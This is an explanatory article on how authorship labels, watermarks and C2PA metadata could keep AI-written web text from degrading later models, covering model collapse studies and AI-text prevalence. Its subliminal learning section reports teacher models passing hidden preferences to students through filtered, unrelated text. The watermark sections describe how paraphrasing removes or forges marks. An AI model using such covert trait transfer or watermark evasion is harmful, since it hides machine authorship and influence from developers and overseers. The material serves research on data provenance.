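# Authorship labels and provenance records as a protection for future AI training data

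## What is training data contamination, and how could an authorship label prevent it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of text called the training corpus. Developers collect much of this text from the public web. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, language models have written a growing part of the public web. A developer who collects web text today therefore trains the next model partly on the output of earlier ones, including any mistakes and habits it contains.

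One proposed protection is the authorship label, a mark or statement showing whether a person, an AI model or both wrote a text. A developer could use these labels to leave machine-written text out of the training corpus or give it less weight. An authorship label is the simplest kind of provenance record, a record of a text's origin and history. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) surveys fuller records, which also document how people and programs processed the data after its creation. It is unclear whether anyone can make authorship labels accurate, and whether accurate labels would prevent contamination.

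### From one model's answer to another's

An imaginary example shows how a chatbot's error can enter training data. An iron footbridge in the town of Elmsby opened in 1847. A guesthouse owner there asks a chatbot for a paragraph of local history for her website, and the chatbot dates the opening to 1874. She changes a few words and publishes the paragraph on a page of things to see nearby, without mentioning the chatbot.

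Some weeks later a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, captures the page. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008, publishes a snapshot roughly once a month. Developers use its archive to help train many of the most widely used models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures in Common Crawl's snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026.

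A developer then turns the snapshots into a corpus. Programs strip out menus and code, drop duplicates and spam, and keep what looks like decent prose. The guesthouse page stays in because it is fluent and correctly spelled. Its few hundred words join a collection that may resemble FineWeb, a refined set of web text with as many as 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), according to Hohensinner and colleagues.

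Training shifts the new model's parameters slightly, making "1874" a more probable continuation of a sentence about the Elmsby footbridge. Few pages mention this bridge, so the shift matters more than it would for a famous one, whose correct date appears on thousands of other pages. When a visitor asks the new model for the date, it answers 1874. If the visitor repeats that in a travel blog, the next crawl will find the date in two places.

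### What counts as contamination

Contamination here means the entry of AI-written text into a training corpus in a way that makes the later model worse. *On the Caveats of AI Autophagy* (Xing, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word a little more broadly, for the mixing of unlabelled synthetic data into datasets that developers scrape from the web. Under the narrower definition, the text has to do harm to count as contamination. If the chatbot had given the right date, the guesthouse page would still be AI-written text in the corpus, but it would have done no damage on the subject of the bridge and might have done some good.

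AI researchers also use "contamination" to describe benchmark questions leaking into a training corpus, so that a model scores well because it has already seen the answers. This makes it harder to measure models accurately. It happens just as easily with text that people wrote, and authorship labels do not help prevent it.

### How much of the web is AI-written

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) give the best-known estimate, that roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from about zero before ChatGPT. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, from August 2022 to May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month with at most one per host. For each address, they extracted the visible text from the oldest archived copy and kept the longest paragraph. They discarded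 the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English.

They then tested four AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. They chose Pangram v3, a commercial product that distinguishes AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written text. The 35% includes both AI-generated and AI-assisted pages, including pages that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

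Nobody knows how often the detector was wrong on the archived pages, because there is no record of who wrote them. Dolezal and colleagues report a test of the detector, Pangram, on 20 AI-written and 20 human-written texts at each of several lengths. It made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. But 20 texts is a small sample, and a detector that wrongly flagged 14% of human writing would still classify 20 human texts correctly about one time in twenty.

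The detector flagged almost nothing in pages from before ChatGPT, which is better evidence that it raises few false alarms. Visokay and colleagues ran a later Pangram product on 20,100 pages from crawls before 2022, and it flagged two. So false alarms probably do not inflate the 35% by much.

It is harder to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that generative search engines cite, includes a test on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had documented as AI-generated. Pangram flagged 58 of the articles, or 55.2%. Some of the other 47 may have had human authors, so the test doesn't give an exact miss rate, but it suggests that Pangram misses some AI text. Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier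 version of Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles. The two agreed on 88.2%, and nearly all the disagreements were over 108 articles that Pangram classified as AI-written and GPTZero classified as human-written. The 35% is a reasonable estimate, but it could be some points too high or too low.

It is an estimate about new websites, though, and a developer trains on text. Several things separate the two.

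A web crawl picks up old pages along with new ones, so AI-written text can make up a smaller share of the whole crawl than of its recent pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of the English-language pages sampled from the July 2026 crawl. The share was 35% among pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release. The 35% figure may not hold for all recent pages, because only about 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and Pew warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web.

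Counting one address per host also matters, because it gives a guesthouse's site the same weight as a national newspaper's. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many well-connected sites link to them. The least connected 90% of domains hold only about 40% of the pages. An estimated 27.5% of those pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most central domains. A sample that counts each site once therefore over-represents the sites where AI text is most common. Sampling only English pages also raises the estimate, which was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

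After correcting for detector errors, Visokay and colleagues put the share across all languages and domains at about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026, and found that it had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. This estimate is closer to what a developer needs, but it is not settled either. Their figure for English-only pages, 32.8%, is more than three times the Pew figure, although both teams used the same open version of Pangram on the same archive, a month apart. The teams chose the detector's threshold by different methods, and Visokay and colleagues also added a second detector for English, left out pages with under 500 characters of text and corrected for missed pages. The correction for missed pages would explain only part of the difference. If the detector catches about 72% of AI text, as it did on one benchmark, a flagged share of 10% becomes roughly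 14%.

Developers turn a crawl into a training corpus by filtering it, repeating the parts they value, and mixing in books, code and older snapshots. Anyone who wants to know the share of AI text in a particular corpus therefore has to measure it in that corpus.

### What can pass from model to model

The wrong date on the Elmsby bridge is an example of propagation, in which something passes from one model to a later one through published text. False claims are the easiest case to picture, but other things propagate too, and a label does not affect them all in the same way.

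A false claim appears in a particular sentence, which someone can in principle check against the town's records. It is unclear whether AI text has made the web less accurate overall. Dolezal and colleagues had a model extract up to five factual claims per page and paid people to check them. They found no significant correlation between a month's share of AI text and its share of refuted claims (−0.19, p = 0.27). This is weak evidence of safety, because fifty checkers with five articles each covered fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest rise in errors.

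Loss of variety is different because it can only be found across a collection, not in a single text. Every page about Elmsby might be accurate and well written, and the collection could still lack the odd subjects, minority opinions and unusual turns of phrase that a wider range of writers would have supplied. A model trained on the narrower collection has less rare material to learn from and produces less of it in turn. The severe form, after repeated rounds, is model collapse. The web already shows signs of narrowing. Dolezal and colleagues compared pages by meaning and found that AI-generated and AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to each other than the remaining pages were (average similarity scores of 0.0701 and 0.0526). They did not match the pages by topic, so part of that gap may come from what people choose to have a chatbot write about. They found no significant change in style.

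Contamination can also involve behavioural traits, which are tendencies in how a model responds rather than in what it asserts, such as flattery, a political lean or a fixed cheerfulness. Hohensinner and colleagues list the spread of biases from one language model to another among the risks of training on generated text. Text that could pass on such traits is already on the web. The AI pages in the Internet Archive sample had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the others. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes, which chatbots favour, rose from about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to about 11 in 2026 on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to shape the style and norms of newer ones through such text. That is reasonable, but these studies measured web pages, and none trained a model on them to see which traits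 it acquired.

A fact-checker could find the wrong date on the guesthouse page, but would have nothing to correct on a page that was only typical or cheerful. Knowing that a model wrote the text therefore gives a developer information about variety and traits that inspecting the page does not. For a false claim, authorship is at best a rough substitute for checking the claim directly.

### What a label has to do

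Suppose someone does want to keep the Elmsby error out of the later model by means of a label. All of the following have to hold:

1. Someone, or some program, attaches a label to the text.
2. The label is true.
3. The label survives when people copy, edit and republish the text.
4. The developer of the later model can read it.
5. The developer acts on it in a way that makes the model better.

Proposals differ mostly in their approach to the first four. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator places in the model's choice of words, and a detector with the right key can find it. Signed metadata is origin information attached to a file and protected by a cryptographic signature, which exposes tampering. Self-declaration is a plain statement by the author or publisher, such as a note at the end of an article. An AI-text detector needs no mark made at the source, and the developer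 uses it to guess the label from the wording.

Labeling the guesthouse page is difficult at every stage. The owner has no reason to declare that she used AI, and Russell and colleagues found that even American newspapers rarely disclose their use of it. Because she changed some of the words, it is also unclear which label would be accurate. Xing and colleagues ask whether text that a person has extensively rephrased still counts as AI-generated, and point out that the literature has drawn no clear line.

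Signed metadata would not have protected her page, because she pasted the words from a chat window into a website editor and no file went with them. A watermark would have stayed in the text, though her edits might have weakened it. Even a label that reaches the published page can be lost or unreadable when the page is collected for training. Common Crawl distributes each page both as a full record, with its code, and as a plain file of body text, which omits any label in the code. A note in the footer can also be lost, since the extraction tool that Dolezal and colleagues used discards footers. Xing and colleagues observe that detecting a watermark often depends on technical details that companies are unwilling to share.

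These losses multiply. In a hypothetical case where 80% of AI-written texts received a label, 80% of those labels were true, 80% of the true labels survived copying, and the developer could read 80% of the surviving labels, about 41% of AI-written texts would reach the developer with a usable label.

The developer's main options are then filtering, which means removing or down-weighting texts before training, and conditioning, which means keeping a text but showing the model a tag that states its source. Filtering out the guesthouse page would remove the wrong date, 1874, along with anything true and useful on the page. The date would still enter the corpus through the travel blog if the visitor wrote that post herself, because the post would be accurately labeled "human".

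## How much harm does unlabelled AI text do to later models?

Unlabelled AI text seriously harms a later model when it replaces human text, but does much less harm when the developer keeps the human text and adds to it. Several teams have found this, mostly with models far smaller than the ones people use. Behavioural traits, by contrast, pass most easily between two copies of the same model. The amount a developer could gain from authorship labels depends on which of these experiments is closest to real training.

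### How model collapse works

A bell curve can stand in for a language model trained only on its predecessor's output. The first curve has a variance, the usual measure of spread, of 1. We draw 100 values from it and fit a second curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve under which those values would have been most probable. We then draw 100 values from the second curve, fit a third to them, and so on.

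The fitted curve uses the average and variance of the draws. The draws lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance tends to be too small. With 100 draws, it is on average 0.99 times the variance of the previous curve. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37% of the original. Most runs end lower than that, with a median of roughly 13%, because a few runs in which the variance grew raise the average. The curve's centre also drifts, because nothing moves it back towards the original average.

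Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average shrinkage, but the variance still falls to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Chance gains and losses multiply from round to round, so a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the starting value.

How fast variance falls depends on the number of draws. With a million draws per round, the expected variance would fall by only about 0.01% in 100 rounds. A large corpus protects rare subjects less, because their survival depends on how often each one appears. If a model would mention the Elmsby footbridge once, on average, in a corpus of its own writing, more than a third of such corpora would not mention it at all. A model trained on one of those corpora alone could not learn about the bridge,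 and neither could its successors.

### The experiment that raised the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, distinguished two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles that data and often has much less variety. They named finite sampling as the main cause. The other causes they gave are that a model may be unable to represent the data exactly and that training may not find the best fit.

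To test this on language, they used OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The next model was trained on these continuations, which made up a dataset of the same size. They repeated this for nine rounds and ran the whole experiment five times.

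Each model was scored by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. Training on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later models that saw no original text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. In one example, the ninth-round model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The damage was minor when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round of training. That run also made ten passes over its data instead of five, so the original text may not explain all of the difference, but the result suggests that a small amount of human text can prevent much of the damage.

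The method used to generate the text probably made the losses larger. It was beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones. Penalising repetition made the results worse, roughly doubling perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need continued access to the original data and to new text that no model wrote. They said it was unclear how anyone could track AI text at scale, and suggested that the organisations building and deploying models share the information needed to determine where text came from. This original argument for labels rests on an experiment in which AI text replaced nearly all the other training text.

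### When the human text stays in the corpus

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add AI text to their older data instead of replacing it, and they tested whether this changes the result. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. In each round, the newest model wrote another collection of the same size. The researchers then trained a fresh model either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original stories.

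Loss is another score for prediction error, and lower is better. A model with 9 million parameters had a loss of 1.82 after training on the original stories. When new text replaced the old, the fourth model in the chain had a loss of 2.39 and the tenth had 2.91. When new text was added to the old instead, the fourth model had a loss of 1.74, slightly lower than the first model's. A model with 126 million parameters showed the same pattern.

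Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could have explained the difference. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the all-AI training set grow at the same rate, and the fourth model's loss still rose, to 2.18. The way the models sampled words also affected the loss. When the researchers made them favour their most probable words more strongly, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth model.

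They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, in which the "model" is a simple rule that predicts an output from d inputs. The original data are T examples whose outputs include random noise with variance σ². The first fitted rule has an expected error of

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The rule's predictions, with new noise added, become the outputs in the next round of data. Under replacement, each round inherits the earlier error and adds another E, so the error after n rounds is n × E, a result that Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the set when they enter it. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted rule by 1/i as much, and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

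E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E.

| Rounds | AI data replace old data | AI data replace old data, in a growing set | AI data accumulate with the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The table gives each model's error as a multiple of the first model's. By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data are original, but the error is less than two-thirds higher than at the start.

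This is a strong answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but some harm is still possible. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the language experiment tested the effect of further rounds of AI text, not the effect of first adding AI text to a human corpus. The image results were also less comforting. When the same team trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, the error rose slowly with each round. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

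### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Researchers can disagree about whether the result from those face models is collapse, because they define the word differently. In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues also use it for the early loss of rare content, which can happen while the average error stays low. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight distinct definitions in the literature, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026).

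A developer deciding whether to pay for labels wants to know how a model trained on mixed text compares with one trained on human text alone. The first model's error can stay bounded and still be higher than the second's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites Kazdan and colleagues (2024) for the finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

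Researchers also disagree about small amounts of AI text. Guo and colleagues cite Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) for "strong" collapse, which a small synthetic fraction can cause. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites Bertrand and colleagues (2024) for nearly the opposite conclusion, that training avoids collapse if each round adds only the latest model's output to the real data and the synthetic share is small. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can stay stable from round to round and still be worse than it would have been without the synthetic text.

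Researchers agree more about the value of new human data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites Alemohammad and colleagues (2024), who found that adding new real data in each round prevented collapse. The public web is closer to this case than to pure replacement. People still write most of it, if Visokay and colleagues are right that about 24% is AI-written.

### Tests on larger models

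Guo and colleagues also tested pure replacement, but with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 billion parameters each, more than fifty times the size of OPT-125m. They ran ten rounds, and in each one the current model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the next model's training data. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original model, so damage could pass from round to round only through the text.

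The researchers then counted 50 kinds of English sentence construction and measured variety by entropy, which is higher when a text uses many constructions evenly. After ten rounds of unfiltered training, the rarest quarter of constructions in Llama 2's output kept 32% of its entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, as did clefts such as "it was the bridge that closed". Context-dependent constructions like these lasted 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 8.7 for basic grammatical patterns. Irregular verb forms became 42.7% less common, and by the third round "wringed" was replacing "wrung".

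This is the narrowing that the bell curve predicts, in real language and at a realistic model size. Part of the narrowing comes from the sampling settings, which exclude the least probable words at each step, but deployed chatbots often use similar settings. The result is artificial because there was no human text after the first round.

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran a similar loop for programming, where a test suite can check whether the output is correct. They used four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, each model wrote programs and the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 of them.

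Every model ended below its starting score. Without any review of the programs, the share of problems Qwen2.5-Coder solved at the first attempt on one benchmark fell from 37.2% to 4.3%, and Code Llama's fell from 28.7% to 13.4%. The models still declined when Song and colleagues kept only programs that passed some review. One review checked that the programs compiled, but a program can compile without doing what the programmer wanted.

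Some of this decline may have little to do with machine authorship. Repeated fine-tuning on a small set of programs can damage a model whoever wrote them, and none of the five main training regimes used 5,000 human-written programs for the same number of steps. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of loop is harmful, but weaker evidence about how much labelling AI-written code would help.

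Keeping old human text also cannot stop later models from going out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes collapse as a combination of imperfect copying and copying from "a world that has moved on". If the Elmsby footbridge closes next spring, a corpus that ends this year won't mention the closure, even if humans wrote all of it. Somebody has to visit the bridge, write down what happened and have a reason to publish it.

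### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In the experiments so far, the text itself became worse or less varied, so a careful enough inspection of the corpus could have found the problem. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that inspection would probably miss, which they called subliminal learning. A "student" model could acquire a preference from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's text, even when that text had no apparent connection with the preference.

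Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same design with open models:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
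4. They asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, such as its favourite animal, 100 times each.

In one set of runs, the teacher model had a strong preference for wolves, and both teacher and student were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. With a different standing instruction, used in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

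The effect was also fragile. When the researchers trained the student with Qwen's default instruction and tested it without one, wolves appeared in at most 13.1% of answers. Its strength depended heavily on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's other parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

A shared starting point helps explain how lists of numbers can pass a preference from one model to another. A teacher model with a preference for wolves picks slightly different numbers from one without it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work showing that the signal depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Training the student to imitate those choices changes its parameters. If the student began as a copy of the teacher, this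 change also tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways, including its preferences among animals. In a model with different parameters, the same numbers may have no connection with wolves.

Most direct tests fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment with Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. There was also no clear transfer from Qwen to OLMo, or for dogs and tigers.

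Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated questions. A student that was a copy of the same Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far below its teacher. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had not been trained to count letters. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on direct examples.

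The latest evidence makes the condition less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their random starting parameters or the order of their training data. They counted a transfer when a student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every comparison student was. Between identical models with 160 million parameters, 97% of runs met this test, and the median increase in probability among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and data order, 19% of runs met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between two different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

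A shared base model is not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters, which contradicts the claim that the effect occurs only with LoRA. This matters for web text because developers train all the parameters when they build a new model from a corpus. But their result comes from a much smaller model, and nobody has shown the effect in a large model trained on an ordinary web crawl.

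The effect should also be weaker on the web than in the experiments. In the experiments, the student trains on thousands of examples from one teacher, all with the same trait. A web corpus mixes the output of many models with human writing, and a model trained from scratch does not start as a copy of any of those models.

However, ordinary prose may transmit more of a model's traits than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through prose even though the researchers had filtered out the trait. Prose leaves more room for related ideas to get past a filter, since a page can describe forests, packs and howling without mentioning wolves.

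### What a perfect label could gain

If every text on the web carried an accurate, readable label and developers used the labels well, they could find human writing published since ChatGPT's release. This matters most for recent events and for subjects that few people have written about. For earlier writing, developers can keep old snapshots of the web, because a capture date before the release is already a good sign that a person wrote the page. The gain from labels would be enormous if the alternative were a corpus made almost entirely of AI text, because labels would let developers avoid the losses in the replacement experiments, but old snapshots already let them avoid that extreme.

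If AI text accumulates alongside human text, the possible gain from removing it is smaller. In the regression model, removing all the synthetic data would reduce the error by at most 39%, from 1.64 times its original value back to that value. That figure applies to a simple rule with a fixed set of real data and isn't a forecast for language models.

In the TinyStories experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' smallest model had a loss of 2.56 after one pass over a fifth of the stories. Adding three rounds of AI text lowered the loss to 2.28, but three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99. A developer who could tell the original stories from the AI-generated ones would therefore have done better to repeat the originals than to add the AI text. This result comes from one tiny model, and repeating text brings diminishing returns, but it suggests that a label can be useful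 even when AI text doesn't cause model collapse.

If small amounts of AI text can do damage, as the work on strong collapse suggests, nearly complete labels would be much more useful than partial ones. Suppose 24% of a corpus is AI text and, as in the earlier hypothetical case, the developer receives usable labels for 41% of that AI text. Removing the labelled texts would lower the AI share only to about 16%, whereas perfect labels would allow the developer to remove all the AI text.

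Labels would let a developer keep more rare constructions and subjects in the corpus by giving extra weight to human writing. They could not restore subjects that people had stopped writing about. They would also be an imprecise guide to variety, since much human writing is repetitive and some AI text covers subjects that are otherwise missing.

Subliminal learning is a reason for labels to name the model that wrote the text, rather than only marking it as AI-written. A developer fine-tuning a copy of Qwen has much more reason to worry about text from Qwen than about text from OLMo. If the labels named the model, the developer could remove the riskiest text and keep the rest. Someone training a new model from scratch would gain less, because the new model would not share its starting parameters with any of the models that wrote the text.

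The label would have to name the base model, not just the product. Two chatbots sold under different names can be fine-tuned copies of the same open model, and one chatbot can run on several models over its lifetime. If the guesthouse owner in Elmsby labelled her page with the name of the chatbot she used, a developer would still need to know which model it ran on when she used it.

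## How can a text carry a record that a machine wrote it?

The company that runs a chatbot can record that a machine wrote an answer by putting a watermark in the wording or attaching signed metadata. If the company does neither, a developer who later finds the text can only guess from the wording whether a machine wrote it.

### A watermark in the choice of words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a watermark that a program adds while the model is writing. For each new word, the program goes through these steps:

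1. It turns the previous word into a number, using a fixed rule that can include a secret key.
2. It uses that number to start a random-number generator, which picks out part of the model's vocabulary as a list of favoured words. The Greek letter γ stands for the share of the vocabulary on the list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every favoured word.
4. It picks the next word at random according to the adjusted scores, then draws a new list for the word after that.

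The program really works with tokens, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.

Adding δ to a word's score multiplies the word's weight by e to the power of δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the footbridge "old" or "handsome", and only "handsome" is on the list. The bonus raises the chance of "handsome" from 50% to about 88%. The bonus has little effect when the next word is almost certain. If the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance after "Barack", that chance falls only to 99.3% even if every other word is on the list. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where the model has more than one likely next word.

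The list can also affect which facts a model states when it is uncertain. If the model gives 1847 and 1874 about the same probability, the list can lead it to choose the wrong date, though a different preceding word could just as easily lead it to choose the right one.

To find the watermark, a detector needs the rule and the key but not the model. It regenerates the list for each of the T words in a text and counts how many words, G, are on their lists. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit them by chance about γT times, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation:

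z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose the Elmsby paragraph has 200 words and γ is 0.5. By chance, about 100 words would be on their lists, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or 4.2. A score that high would occur by chance in roughly one human text in 90,000.

Real watermarks can be much stronger than this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had Meta's OPT-1.3B write about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens each, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. The passages contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, which gives a z of 8.4. With a threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, typically because the model was reproducing human writing it had memorised. A developer might not mind missing those, since a person originally wrote the words.

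### How edits and chance affect the score

If the guesthouse owner rewrites the second half of her paragraph, the 100 words she leaves alone still include about 65 favoured words, and the 100 new words include about 50 by chance. The total is 115 and z falls to 2.1, well under the threshold.

Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because each word also determines the list for the next. A word keeps its place on the right list only if both it and the word before it are unchanged. Ten scattered changes would lower z from 4.2 to about 3.8. If she replaces half the words at random, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs stay intact, and z falls to about 1.1. A paragraph with the stronger watermark from the OPT test would still score about 7.6 after ten changes, but only 2.1 after she replaced a random half of the words.

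A watermark in a long text is harder to remove by changing individual words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them favoured. Someone who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can put at most 400 off their lists, since each change can also affect the token after it. Even then, the score is 6.3. But people rarely reword a text one token at a time. They can ask another chatbot to paraphrase it, and a thorough paraphrase leaves few of the original pairs of adjacent tokens.

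The rate of false alarms depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 4, the detector wrongly flags about 0.0032% of human texts, or about 32,000 in every billion. Losing those texts would hardly affect a training corpus, though it could matter to the people who wrote them. Raising the threshold to 6 would reduce false alarms to about one in a billion, but a 200-word text would then need at least 143 favoured words to be flagged, and the Elmsby paragraph would pass as human even before the owner changed it.

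The calculation assumes that each word is an independent trial, which repetition violates. If "footbridge" happens to be on the list of favoured words that follows "iron", a human-written page that uses "iron footbridge" twenty times gets twenty favoured words from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues correct for this by counting each pair of words only once.

A developer would also have to test each page for the watermarks of many companies. An operator could use a separate key for each of its base models, so that a match would identify the model, which a developer needs to know to guard against subliminal learning. But each extra key increases the chance of a false alarm. With 50 keys and a threshold of 4, about 1.6 million of a billion human texts would match at least one key.

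The developer also needs access to the test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that an operator could publish the detection program, or keep it private and answer queries about particular texts. Someone filtering billions of pages would much prefer a published program. But anyone who can regenerate the lists can also reword a text until the watermark disappears, or choose words by hand so that a human text appears to have one.

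### How Google's SynthID differs

Google's watermark for text, SynthID, also uses a key and the preceding words, but it chooses each word through a knockout tournament instead of adding a bonus to the model's scores. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes the method. The program draws candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities, and the key gives each candidate a series of random-looking scores, each 0 or 1. Candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. Each round uses the next score in the series, and the final winner becomes the next word.

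In ordinary text, a word's score is 1 about half the time. In a single round between two different words, the winner's score is 1 three-quarters of the time, because it is 0 only if both candidates have a 0. A detector with the key recalculates the scores for a whole text and checks whether their average is higher than expected for ordinary text. SynthID is also weak on predictable text, because the tournament makes no difference when both candidates are the same word, such as "Obama".

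With two candidates in each match, the tournament leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged when averaged over the random scores. Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that it made no significant difference to users' ratings.

SynthID calculates its scores from the four preceding tokens, while the basic Kirchenbauer design uses one. Using four tokens makes accidental repetition less of a problem, but one changed token can spoil up to five scores instead of two.

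### Signed metadata and the clipboard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for signed metadata. Its technical specification (C2PA, 2026) describes a record that a camera, an editing program or an AI service can attach to a file. The record contains assertions, which are statements about the file's history, such as which device made it or how it was edited. A "claim" lists the assertions, and the signer uses a private cryptographic key to sign the claim.

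One of the assertions ties the record to the file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. Software checks the record by recalculating the hash, verifying the signature, and confirming that a recognised authority issued the signer's certificate. If all three checks pass, the reader knows that the holder of the signing key attached these statements to exactly these contents. An editing program that supports the standard keeps the old record and adds a new one describing its changes.

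This suits photographs, because image formats have room for extra data. Plain text is only a string of characters, so the guesthouse owner copies the chatbot's answer without any attached record.

One way round this is to store the record separately from the text. C2PA's guidance for implementers suggests an online repository for formats that cannot hold a record, and gives text as an example. A developer who found the Elmsby paragraph would need a way to look up its record. The specification allows for this with "soft bindings", which can be a fingerprint that also matches near copies or a watermark hidden in the content. If a watermark in the wording survived, the developer could use it to find the signed record.

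### Hiding the record among the characters

Version 2.3 of the standard added a way to put the record into the text itself. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, explains the method. Unicode, which gives every written character a number, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors" meant to specify which form of the preceding character to display. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can convert each byte of the signed record into one of these invisible characters and add the whole string to the text.

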